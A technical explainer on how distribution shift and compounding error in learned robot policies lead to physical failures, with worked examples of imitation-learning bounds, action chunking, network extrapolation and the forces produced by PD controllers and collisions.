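# Distribution shift as a cause of physical failures in robots

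## Robots that learn and conditions they were not trained on

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a machine-learning system was trained and those in which it is used. In a program that sorts photographs, the usual failure from such a difference is a wrong label. A robot turns its output into motion, so a similar mismatch can make it push or hit something, fall or crash. The problem concerns robot arms, legged and humanoid robots, drones and driverless cars, because engineers now build learned components into all of them.

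A robot's policy is the learned program that turns its observations into actions. An input or situation unlike those in the training data is out-of-distribution, and one that resembles them is in-distribution. The boundary is vague, and Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that researchers have no generally agreed definition of out-of-distribution data.

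### From sensor to motor

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints. Fifty times a second, software reads the angle and speed of every joint, and an inertial sensor supplies the body's tilt and rotation. Sensing the robot's own body in this way is called proprioception. The software combines these readings with those from the previous nine steps and a description of the motion the robot should perform next. A neural network with 42 million parameters then takes one or two milliseconds to compute a position target for each joint, which is the angle the joint should reach.

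A separate program sends the latest position targets to the motors 500 times a second, so each set is sent about ten times before the next one replaces it. The targets don't specify force, so a PD controller, a simple low-level rule, sets the motor torque at each joint from the gap between the target and actual angles and from the joint's speed. In *HumanoidNDM* (2026), which uses the same robot, the software also clips the torque to the hardware's limits. According to *Reusing Locomotion Training Recipes Across Humanoids via Body-Aligned Virtual Joints* (2026), most walking controllers trained with reinforcement learning also output desired joint angles, which a PD controller commonly converts to torque.

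The PD controller has no information about whether a target suits the situation, so it drives the joint towards a disastrous angle by the same rule as a sensible one. Luo and colleagues added a watchdog that stops the robot when any joint turns too fast, but a wrong target can also produce a slow movement.

Drones and cars often have a longer chain of modules. In the delivery drone that Sinha and colleagues use as their running example, one learned module recognises objects, another predicts how they will move, a planner picks a route and low-level controllers drive the propellers. An error in the first module can reach the propellers only through the others, which may or may not pass it on.

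### How a policy learns

In imitation learning, engineers train a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a function from observations to actions by supervised learning. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had an operator move two small arms by hand while two larger arms copied the motion. A computer recorded joint positions and four webcam streams at 50 hertz. About 50 demonstrations, or ten minutes of data, were enough for a policy to open a condiment cup or slot in a battery with 80–90% success, though an error of a few millimetres can spoil either task. The policy has no example to copy for an object position that never occurs in those ten minutes.

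The same work introduced action chunks to robot learning. An action chunk is a short sequence of future actions that the policy predicts at once and partly carries out before taking in a new observation. With chunks of length k, the policy makes k times fewer decisions per task. This leaves fewer opportunities for compounding error, in which small mistakes grow because each one leads to a less familiar state. But each chunk is based on a single observation. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) points out that if computing the chunk takes time, the physical state may have changed by the time the robot carries out the actions. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by querying the policy at every step and averaging the overlapping predictions.

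Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward, usually in simulation. Luo and colleagues rewarded their simulated humanoid for matching 611 hours of recorded human movement. They defined part of the training distribution numerically: the simulator drew the ground's coefficient of static friction from between 0.3 and 1.6, and pushed the robot sideways at up to half a metre per second. The team also removed stair climbing and seated activities from the recordings because their robot, the G1, could not physically perform them. The training therefore did not cover stair climbing or floors with a friction coefficient of 0.1.

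Simulation differs from the real world even when skills transfer very well between them. In tests of 124 motions, the simulated robot succeeded at all of them and the real robot at 123. But the average position error of the feet rose from 29.0 millimetres in simulation to 53.7 on the real robot, while that of the upper body barely changed (21.8 to 22.2). Luo and colleagues attribute the larger foot error to real-world contact.

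A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Developers start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot data. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write a VLA as a policy π(Aₜ | oₜ), where the observation oₜ holds the images, the instruction and usually the proprioception at time t, and Aₜ is a chunk of future actions. Most recent models have three to seven billion parameters, and most receive no record of what happened before the present moment. Speed is also a limit. RT-2, the first VLA, produced one to three actions a second in 2023, and OpenVLA produced about six in 2024. At six actions a second, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost a quarter of a metre between actions. Newer models use chunks to command motors at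 50 hertz or more, but they take in new images less often.

Kadam and Parsa collect mixed evidence on whether web data helps vision-language-action models (VLAs) handle unfamiliar scenes. One such model, π0.5, has cleaned homes absent from its training data. Web data mainly helped it with objects that the robot data lacked, and the effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. Data from other robots and other environments mattered more in unseen homes.

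On humanoids, a VLA usually sends commands to a separate movement policy. Luo and colleagues connected a VLA to their controller, and the combined system averaged 75% success over five tasks, such as picking up a carrot or using a pedal to open a bin. Because the two policies are trained on different data, a situation can resemble one policy's training data but not the other's.

### Three kinds of shift

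A model receives an input x, for which the correct output is y. Training examples come from a joint distribution p_train(x, y), and the cases in use come from p_test(x, y). Distribution shift means that these two distributions differ. Because p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), the difference can come from a change in any of these factors.

**Covariate shift** changes p(x), the distribution of inputs, but leaves p(y | x) the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. The correct label for a tree is the same at night, but the tree looks different in the images. Even small changes in the inputs can cause failures. Kadam and Parsa report a test in which OpenVLA and another VLA, π0, both scored above 90% on a standard set of simulated arm tasks but fell to 0% after the testers moved the objects slightly from their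 training positions.

**Label shift** changes p(y), how often each answer is correct, and leaves p(x | y) alone. Take a pedestrian detector that a company moves to a country with more people on the streets. Suppose that a blurred upright shape is four times as likely to appear if a pedestrian is there as if a post is. If one such object in ten was a pedestrian in the training data, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 31% that the shape is a person. If four in ten are pedestrians in the new country, the same shape is a person with a probability of about 73%. A detector that still applies the old rate will miss people. (So p(y | x) moves as well, but only because the base rate did.)

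**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between the input x and the output y. For example, a drone may use a learned model of its own dynamics to predict its next movement from its current state and command. As the motors wear, the same command in the same state produces less thrust, so the prediction can be dangerously wrong even when every input resembles the training data. A check on the inputs alone may therefore miss the problem.

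A model can also fail when the training and test distributions are the same. Sinha and colleagues point out that a finite training set still represents rare inputs poorly.

### Actions that change the next input

A robot's actions affect its next input, whereas an image classifier's mistakes have no influence on the next photograph. The distribution of a robot's inputs therefore depends on its policy as well as on the world, and the robot can encounter inputs unlike its training data even when its surroundings have not changed. For example, if a car steers slightly too far left, its next camera image shows the road from further left. If the human demonstrator always kept to the middle of the lane, the training data contains no examples of what to do from that position.

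Sinha and colleagues describe a subtler kind of distribution shift, which the robot itself causes. Engineers fly a drone slowly and cautiously to record how other aircraft and people react to it, and train a prediction model on the recordings. If the drone then flies aggressively, the others react differently and the model becomes unreliable. Because the shift depends on how the drone flies, the drone can also limit it by avoiding sharp manoeuvres where it has little data.

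A robot's successive inputs also resemble each other. A driverless car's vision model learns from shuffled images of many trips in all weathers, but a single trip may take place entirely in fog. The model's errors then come one after another, and a planner that can handle one missed detection may not be able to handle twenty in a row.

### Unusual inputs and harmful ones

An unfamiliar input does not always matter. Sinha and colleagues compare a drone that fails to detect a distant bird of an unknown breed with one that misses a nearby tree. The bird may be the less familiar image, but the drone is more likely to hit the tree. The harm from an error depends on distance, speed, and how the rest of the robot uses the erroneous output. At high speed, failing to detect an obstacle in a single image can make a collision unavoidable.

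Sinha and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge the competence of the whole system. A score for how unusual an image looks is only a useful first step. The same reasoning applies after an accident. An investigator who finds something unusual in the scene still has to show that it changed the policy's output and that the output caused the harm.

### When to blame distribution shift

The design assumptions for an automated vehicle are formally called its operational design domain. This is the maker's written commitment about the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. These conditions need not match the training data. For example, a maker may include heavy rain in the domain but have very little rain in its recordings. An operator may also send a vehicle outside the domain.

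Three questions settle how far distribution shift explains an accident:

1. Was the condition outside the training data or the design assumptions?
2. Does the system work inside them?
3. Was the hardware sound?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the case for distribution shift is strong, provided the unfamiliar condition also led to the harmful command. The question about normal performance is easy to forget. Luo and colleagues tested their VLA-driven humanoid on carrying a drinks can to a bin and stepping on the pedal, the hardest task they set it, and it succeeded in six of ten trials. If the same robot dropped a can in a stranger's kitchen, the unfamiliar setting would be a poor explanation, because the robot often failed at the task in its developers' own tests.

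Outsiders often cannot tell which conditions a robot's training data covered. Kadam and Parsa found that only 16 of 43 works on robot manipulation give a single count of the recorded episodes, and such a count does not show the conditions in which the episodes were recorded. For commercial robots, the stated design conditions may be the only evidence.

Hardware faults are distinct from distribution shift, although some failures involve both. *HumanoidNDM* treats a two-kilogram bucket of water in the robot's hand and a damaged arm motor as examples of the same gap between training and deployment. That makes sense if the goal is a policy that adapts to both. When assigning a cause to a failure, however, the bucket is shift, because every part of the robot works as specified, and the damaged motor is a hardware fault. A frozen camera image is both, because the camera failed and the policy then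 acted on an input that its training may never have included.

Deliberate attack is another separate cause of failure. An attacker who searches for a pattern that fools a camera does produce an out-of-distribution input, but how often this happens depends on the attacker, so it is weak evidence about failures in ordinary use. An attacker who takes over the command link can cause a failure without any unusual input.

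Some robots replay a recorded motion without sensing anything around them. If such a robot strikes a spectator while dancing, no policy misinterpreted the scene, because the robot did not observe it. The controller of Luo and colleagues is an intermediate case. It can follow a pre-recorded clip while using proprioception to keep its balance, but its tracking policy has no camera input and so cannot detect a child who steps in close until contact. The lack of vision would explain the collision. If the robot then fell, the cause could be distribution shift, if the push was stronger than those in training.

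Hand-written rules also fail outside the conditions they were designed for. A rule that cuts motor power in an emergency, written for a wheeled robot, makes a walking robot collapse. This is a *design-condition failure* rather than distribution shift in the strict sense, because the rule was not learned from training data. Many robots combine learned modules with hand-written rules, and investigators often need the robot's internal logs to tell which of them produced the command that caused the failure.

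## How small errors grow, and what a network outputs outside its data

Each small mistake moves the robot into a state less like those in its training data, so errors can compound until a deviation of a millimetre becomes a collision, even if nothing around the robot has changed.

### A deviation of one millimetre per step

Suppose that a gripper should follow a straight line above a table, and let e(t) be its distance from that line in millimetres after t steps. At every step the policy adds a fresh mistake of 1 mm. The deviation that already exists also changes, because the policy responds to it and so do the arm's mechanics. Together they multiply it by a factor a:

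e(t+1) = a · e(t) + 1

With a = 0.8, the robot removes a fifth of the deviation at each step. The deviation settles near 5 mm, where each step removes 1 mm and adds 1 mm of new error. With a = 1, the robot corrects nothing, and the gripper is 20 mm off after 20 steps. With a = 1.2, it is 26 mm off after 10 steps and about 187 mm off after 20. A robot that receives 50 commands a second takes 20 steps in 0.4 seconds.

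Greater accuracy helps little when a is above 1. If the fresh mistake is only 0.5 mm, the gripper still passes 187 mm, just four steps later than it would with the larger mistake. Bringing a below 1 stops the errors from compounding.

In a real policy, the value of a varies with the robot's state. The policy may correct errors well close to the demonstrations and badly further away, so a robot can work reliably until one larger disturbance carries it too far. Distribution shift can cause that disturbance, for example when glare shifts an object's apparent position and makes the fresh mistake larger. It can also change a itself, as when the robot is given a heavier tool.

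### The quadratic bound and DAgger

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on this growth. Take a task of T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the expected total cost of the learned policy and J(π*) that of the expert. One factor of T is there because the policy has T opportunities to make its first mistake, each with a probability of roughly ε. The other is there because the first mistake may lead to a state that the expert never visited. The value of ε implies nothing about such states, so the policy may then pay the full cost at every remaining step.

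For example, suppose ε is 0.001. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, a policy would make 0.1 mistakes on average in 100 steps, but the bound allows 10. In 1,000 steps the figures are 1 and 1,000, so the bound no longer rules out a mistake at every step. Ross and Bagnell also constructed a problem in which the average number of mistakes does grow with the square of T. This is the worst case, and in many tasks the number grows more slowly.

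Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects expert advice in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task, and a computer records the states it visits.
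3. The expert labels each of these states with the action that he or she would have taken there.
4. Engineers add the labelled states to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a cost of no more than J(π*) + uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest average error that any policy of the chosen type can reach on the states collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to εT. But when recovery is impossible, as when a robot has dropped a glass or fallen down a staircase, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over behaviour cloning disappears.

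Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, whose track floats in space so that the kart can fall off. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more data, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the behaviour-cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no example of what to do right next to one. A robot arm pressing against the edge of a drawer may be stuck for the same reason, but it exerts real force on the drawer.

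DAgger is harder to use on a physical robot than in a game because a partly trained policy has to control the machine, and the states where labels are most needed are often the ones just before a crash.

### Why continuous actions are harder

Foster, Block and Misra later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that with a suitable training objective behaviour cloning's errors need not grow with the length of the task, contrary to the belief that they must grow quadratically. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that both this result and the older quadratic bound depend on matching the expert's actions exactly. A policy can do that when it selects a word or a chess move. But when it chooses a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, an output of 10.01 degrees instead of 10 counts as a mistake. A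 policy with continuous actions can therefore be extremely accurate and still have an error rate ε of 1, which makes the bound T²ε useless.

Simchowitz and colleagues therefore measured the size of errors instead of counting them, and proved that they can grow exponentially. Their main result assumes the following:

- The learner has only the expert's demonstrations. It cannot try out actions, and it does not know the robot's dynamics, meaning the rule by which a state and an action produce the next state.
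- The dynamics are stable. If two copies of the robot start slightly apart and receive the same commands, the gap between them after t steps is at most Cρᵗ times the original gap, where C is a constant and ρ is below 1. The robot is also stable in this sense when the expert controls it.
- The learned policy is "simple". It looks only at the current state, its average action changes smoothly with that state, and any randomness in its actions is the same everywhere.

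Under these assumptions, there are tasks in which the error in use is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the error on the expert's data, where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result applies to every method that learns from the demonstrations alone, including reinforcement learning on recorded data.

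Errors can explode even in a system that is stable by itself. The proof uses a pair of systems that produce identical demonstrations. In both, the expert never drifts sideways, so the data contains no example of how the expert would correct a sideways error. A policy that copies the demonstrated actions also cancels an interaction between the two directions of motion that one of the systems needs to remain stable. For one choice of numbers in the construction, each step then multiplies a sideways error by 1.4 + k in one system and by k − 0.9 in the other, where k is the sideways response the policy has learned. These factors always differ by 2.3, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1, as they must for the error to shrink in both systems. Even with the best compromise, k = −0.25, the error grows by 15% per step in both systems.

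In simulations of such a system, ordinary behaviour cloning did worse in the long run than random actions, whose errors did not accumulate. During training, the policy's error in use rose while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Engineers who test a policy only against recorded demonstrations could therefore see its scores improve as the robot gets worse.

The result need not hold for richer policies. In a simplified one-dimensional problem where the policy does not know whether to push left or right, it can try one direction and then the other, which requires a memory or a clock. It can also act randomly, with the amount of randomness depending on the state, or switch abruptly between responses at different distances. Policies that output action chunks fall outside the definition of a simple policy, as do diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from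 random numbers. Both did better than ordinary behaviour cloning in the simulations.

None of this helps if the dynamics themselves are unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the error can then grow like 2ᵀ, again up to a ceiling, for every type of policy that learns only from the expert's demonstrations. A two-legged robot is a plausible example of unstable dynamics, since a small lean becomes a fall if nothing corrects it. But even simple behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

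These theorems describe the worst case for constructed systems, and a typical robot task may not behave this way. They still show that a stable robot, a competent expert and a low training error do not together guarantee safe behaviour.

### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) identified conditions in which these two common practices prevent errors from growing exponentially. Simchowitz and Pfrommer worked on both this paper and the earlier negative result.

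Action chunks help when the dynamics are stable without feedback. During a chunk, the policy does not respond to its own deviation, so it cannot make the deviation worse, and the dynamics have time to shrink it. If each new decision multiplies a deviation by 4 and the dynamics then shrink it by 20% per step, a policy that decides at every step multiplies the deviation by 3.2 each time. With seven-step chunks, the deviation is multiplied by 4 × 0.8⁷, or about 0.84, from one decision to the next, so it shrinks toward zero.

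Zhang and colleagues proved that if a policy predicts long enough chunks of actions, its error in use is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, however long the task lasts. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. The robot must carry out each chunk before replanning, because the guarantee does not hold for a policy that replans after every step. The proof also assumes that the learned policy would be stable in the dynamics it has implicitly learned, even if these differ from the real ones.

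Robot arms often get the necessary stability from their low-level controllers. If a policy outputs desired hand positions, a PD controller pulls the hand towards them, which reduces small disturbances. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions sharply raised the success rate without changing the trained network. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that lacks this stability, chunks made performance much worse.

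For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations, before the motors carry them out. The noise pushes the robot off its usual path, and the recording shows how the expert brings it back. If a driver always keeps to the middle of the lane during demonstrations, the noise would supply the missing examples of steering back from the edge.

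The data must record the expert's intended action, without the added noise. On HalfCheetah, training on the noisy actions was catastrophic, but adding the same noise and recording the intended actions improved performance. The data must also include some undisturbed demonstrations, because noise moves the average path away from the expert's normal one. If the expert can stabilise the robot and the dynamics and policies are smooth, the policy's error in use is at most proportional to T times its error on the mixed data. On HalfCheetah, one round of noisy demonstrations did about as well as DAgger, without putting an unfinished policy in control.

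The smoothness condition is restrictive for robots that touch things, because forces change abruptly when a hand meets a table. Zhang and colleagues also caution that uniform random noise may be undesirable in highly dexterous work.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared action chunks with a delayed policy, which decides at every step but uses an observation from several steps earlier. Over 90 simulated tasks, the delayed policy did as well as chunks or better. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so making fewer decisions cannot be the main reason chunks work. Delay helps partly because people react late, so the demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had recorded ten steps before. Lazzati and colleagues agree that using older observations reduces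 compounding error. They also find that a chunked policy becomes more robust because it learns to predict the same action from several different delays, which has an effect similar to averaging several models.

Stability may also be less common than the theory assumes. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested for it in 12 simulated robot-arm tasks. At many points in each task, Goyal disturbed one action by about the policy's typical error and recorded whether the deviation grew or shrank over the following steps. Most measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify, but among the clear ones, the deviation grew more often than it shrank. Where it grew, letting the policy replan after every step rarely made it clearly shrink instead.

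Deviations grew more slowly than in the worked example. The median rate corresponds to a = 1.009 in demonstrations of picking up a can and about 1.017 in demonstrations of fitting a square nut onto a peg. Over 24 steps, these rates enlarge a deviation by 24% and 50%. Most of the growth came early, so extending the rates to hundreds of steps would overstate the later growth. The measurements are consistent with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, but they suggest that its main condition often fails or holds only weakly in practice.

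### What a network outputs far from its data

The bounds on compounding error allow for any output in unfamiliar states. Real networks' outputs are more regular, but researchers have found two quite different patterns in them.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at their edges. They found that outside the training data, the output soon follows a straight line in any direction away from the origin. Straight lines fitted to the outputs there accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

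Such a network fails wherever the correct answer curves. If it has learned y = x² for inputs up to 4 and then continues with the slope at that point, 8, it outputs 64 at x = 10 instead of 100. It can extend a straight-line relationship correctly, but only if the training data covers every direction. Errors were much larger when one input had been constant during training. If a robot's demonstrators always used a table of the same height, its training data has this defect.

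The formal proof covers an idealised two-layer network of unlimited width, trained on squared error. Experiments with other depths and widths gave the same pattern. Many current networks use smoother units instead of ReLUs, and Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that the theorem does not automatically extend to these networks. A single GELU, a popular unit of this type, flattens out on one side, but in their test a whole network of GELUs diverged from the correct answer on both sides.

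Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs often move towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. The constant is close to the best answer that a network could give without looking at the input at all:

f* = the value f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

where L is the training loss and the yᵢ are the N correct answers in the training data. For squared error, f* is the average of those answers. For a classifier it is the overall frequency of each class. The pattern appeared in eight datasets of images and text, with three training losses and two kinds of network. There were exceptions, including images that an attacker had altered in order to fool the network.

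Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the network's inner layers. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds a learned constant. The signal from a familiar input matches the weights and stays strong, but the signal from an unfamiliar input matches them less well and shrinks from layer to layer, until the added constants largely determine the output.

The two findings concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues let the input values grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues keep them within a fixed range in their theoretical analysis and use high-dimensional inputs such as images in their experiments. A joint turning at twice its highest training speed resembles the first case, while a foggy camera image resembles the second because its pixel values are ordinary and only their arrangement is new. A policy that receives both images and proprioception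 could show either pattern or a mixture.

### Absolute position targets and relative motions

Neither group tested robot policies, and Kang and colleagues leave imitation learning to future work, so any implications for robots are inferred. Those implications depend on whether the policy outputs absolute position targets, such as "joint at 60 degrees", or relative motions, such as "two degrees further".

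If a policy trained on squared error outputs absolute position targets, the constant it reverts to is the average position in the demonstrations. For a joint that spent half its time at 20 degrees and half at 100, the average is 60, a position that may occur in no demonstration. If the joint were at 100 degrees when the policy reverted, it would suddenly receive a target 40 degrees away. The PD controller would respond with a large torque and move the arm towards the average posture, through anything in its path.

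If the network outputs relative motions, the constant is the average movement. Movements in opposite directions largely cancel over a whole task, so the arm would almost stop. Even so, an average of 0.2 mm per step at 50 steps a second would move it a centimetre each second. Nearly stopping is fairly safe for an arm in free space, but not for a walking robot in mid-stride.

Many current policies, including diffusion policies, generate varied actions rather than an average one. By analogy with the classifiers, they might revert to the overall mix of demonstrated actions outside their training data. The robot would then make movements that each looked normal but were unrelated to the scene in front of it.

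Linear extrapolation can also make a deviation grow. Let e be how far a joint has gone beyond its training range, and suppose the policy's output changes by β for each unit of e. If the output is a relative motion, the next deviation is (1 + β)e, so the deviation shrinks only when β is between −2 and 0. If the output is an absolute target that the motors reach within one step, the next deviation is βe, so the deviation shrinks when β is between −1 and 1. In many demonstrations the target is just ahead of the joint's current position, so a policy could easily learn a β close to 1. A β of 1.2 would reproduce the runaway case of the worked example, until the joint reached its mechanical limit or hit something.

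Absolute targets have an advantage over relative motions inside an action chunk. If one absolute target is wrong by a millimetre and the next is right, the PD controller removes the error. A relative motion that is wrong by a millimetre shifts every later position in the chunk by the same amount, and the policy cannot correct this until it receives a new observation. Engineers can make a sudden jump in an absolute target less dangerous by limiting how far the target may move per step, but this only slows the arm's movement toward the wrong position.

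## How a wrong command becomes physical force

The damage from a wrong position target depends on what is in the way when the motors act on it. The robot may press against an obstacle for as long as the target stays out of reach. It may also strike the obstacle at speed, in which case the force depends mainly on mass and speed because the collision is over before the controller can do much about it.

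### The PD law and a blocked arm

For a single joint, the PD controller computes the motor torque τ as

τ = Kp(q* − q) − Kd·q̇

where q* is the position target, q is the measured angle and q̇ is the joint's speed. Kp and Kd are constants that engineers choose. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and the second acts like a brake that grows with speed.

When an obstacle stops the arm, q̇ is zero and the braking term vanishes. The spring term remains because q can't reach q*, so the motor goes on pushing. At the hand, the force is roughly

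F = K · d

where K is the stiffness in newtons per metre and d is the distance from the hand to the unreachable target. Suppose that the target lies 20 cm beyond the obstacle. With a stiffness of 550 N/m, which Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoftMimic*, measured for a simulated humanoid trained to track motions exactly, the force is 110 N, about the weight of an 11 kg object. With 20,000 N/m, as a rigid factory arm might have, it would be 4,000 N if the motors were strong enough.

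If a joint's motor can supply at most 87 newton-metres, the arm can push with at most 174 N at a point half a metre from the joint. The stiff arm reaches that limit when the target is 9 mm beyond the obstacle, and the soft arm reaches it at 32 cm. The torque limit offers less protection closer to the joint, because the same torque produces 870 N at 10 cm from the axis.

For a single joint, the stiffness at a point on the arm is K = Kp/r², where Kp is the joint's gain and r is the point's distance from the joint. A gain of 50 newton-metres per radian gives about 556 N/m at 30 cm and 139 N/m at 60 cm. If the policy that reverts to an average posture sends a joint at 100 degrees a target of 60, the gap is 40 degrees, or 0.70 radians, and the same gain produces a torque of 35 newton-metres. The arm then pushes with about 116 N on anything that blocks it 30 cm from the joint.

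Commands for relative motion can also build up force, depending on how the software applies them. Suppose a policy commands a 2 mm movement into a wall 50 times a second. If the software adds each movement to the previous target, the target is 10 cm inside the wall after one second, and an arm with a stiffness of 550 N/m presses with 55 N. If the software adds each movement to the measured position of the hand, the target stays 2 mm ahead of the hand and the force stays at about 1 N.

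If the obstacle slides away, the arm springs towards its target and can hit whatever is in its path. The motors can do up to ½Kd² of work during this movement. For the soft arm with a 20 cm gap, that is 11 joules, minus the energy the braking term absorbs.

### Why demonstrations contain targets inside objects

A policy for a position-controlled arm sometimes has to output a target inside a solid object, because the arm has no other way to press on anything. Demonstrations of contact tasks therefore contain many such targets.

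Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this with pairs of low-cost arms, in which a follower arm copies a leader arm that an operator moves by hand. To press a stiff button, the operator moves the leader past the point where the follower has stopped at the button's surface. The recorded command then lies beyond the surface, and the follower's controller converts the gap between the commanded and actual positions into force. When the team pressed the follower against a digital scale, the force rose almost in proportion to the gap (R² above 0.95 in every direction tested). The stiffness, or force per unit of gap, depended on the arm's posture. It changed by 60% sideways and 81% vertically between a contracted and an extended pose, so the same gap can produce quite different forces in different parts of the workspace.

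The team then trained policies on either the follower's actual positions or the leader's commands. Policies that copied the actual positions stopped at the surface of a microwave's door button and failed to press it in all 20 trials. Those that copied the commands succeeded in 14 or 18 of 20 trials, depending on the type of network.

These useful gaps can become dangerous when a surface is nearer than it was in the demonstration. If the demonstrated target lies 2 cm inside the surface, an arm with a stiffness of 550 N/m presses with 11 N. If the surface is then 3 cm nearer and the policy outputs the same target, the gap grows to 5 cm and the force to 27.5 N, which is probably harmless. For an arm with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m, the force would rise from 400 N to 1,000 N, or to the motors' limit if that is lower.

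A policy that receives only camera images and the follower's position has no direct measure of this gap. Xu and colleagues gave some policies the recent commands as well, so that the network could compare the arm's commanded motion with its actual motion. They then attached a 500-gram weight to the arm and changed the scene, without retraining the policies. The policy without the commands fell from 18 successes in 20 trials to none in 10, while the policy with them fell from 20 in 20 to 8 in 10. The comparison gives a rough measure of force only when the arm is moving slowly in firm contact, because in fast motion delay and inertia create a gap even when the arm touches nothing.

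### Why exact tracking teaches a robot to resist

Low gains do not guarantee a soft robot, because the policy chooses the targets. Margolis and colleagues argue that the reward matters more than the gains, and that a common way of training humanoids accidentally rewards stiffness. Engineers reward the simulated robot for following a reference motion closely, and they push it at random during training to teach it to keep its balance. The robot is still rewarded for following the motion during a push, so the policy gets the most reward by resisting the push.

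Suppose the PD controllers alone give the hand a stiffness of 200 N/m. A steady push of 30 N would then move the hand 15 cm away from a fixed target. The policy can learn to shift the target 12 cm against the push, because doing so raises its reward. The hand then ends up only 3 cm from its position in the reference motion. The person pushing now feels a stiffness of 30/0.03 = 1,000 N/m, five times that of the PD controllers alone, with the same gains.

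The policy can respond to a push without a force sensor, because its recent joint positions, speeds and targets contain enough information to infer one. But a wall that blocks the arm produces much the same readings. If the policy responds by moving its target further into the wall, the hand doesn't get any closer to the reference motion, and the force rises until the policy's corrections or the motors reach a limit.

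Margolis and colleagues trained two policies under the same pushes, rewarding one for yielding and training the other only to track the reference motion. Despite its practice with pushes, the tracking-only policy produced large force spikes in simulation when it followed a motion for picking up a 20 cm box but the boxes were wider. On the real robot, it damaged the boxes or exceeded the torque limit.

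Luo and colleagues' humanoid controller was also trained with a tracking reward and random pushes, so by the same argument it should resist an unexpected obstacle too. Training a robot to keep its balance in a wider range of conditions can therefore make unplanned contact more forceful. Leaving out the pushes would be a poor remedy, because a robot never pushed in training might fall the first time it is shoved.

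### The force of an impact

In a collision, the robot's momentum matters more than its position target. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli reconstruct the calculation behind the industrial safety limits in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). In this calculation, a robot with effective mass m_R and speed v hits a stationary body part with effective mass m_H, and the tissue between them acts as a spring of stiffness k.

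1. The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is v · m_R/(m_R + m_H).
2. The moving masses have by then lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = m_R · m_H/(m_R + m_H) is called the reduced mass.
3. If nothing dissipates this energy, the compressed tissue holds all of it. A spring under a force F holds F²/(2k).
4. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force:

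F = v√(μk)

The values for people come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for people who work alongside industrial robots. For the face, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a force limit of 65 N, a tissue stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 4.4 kg. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) explains that the specification allows a simple estimate of the robot's effective mass, which is the mass of the load plus half the mass of the moving parts.

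An arm with 12 kg of moving parts that carries a 1 kg object has an effective mass of 7 kg, so μ = 7 × 4.4/11.4 = 2.7 kg. With k = 75,000 N/m, the square root of μk is 450, so each metre per second of speed adds 450 N. The arm reaches the 65 N limit at 0.14 m/s. At 1 m/s it would hit the face with 450 N, about seven times the limit.

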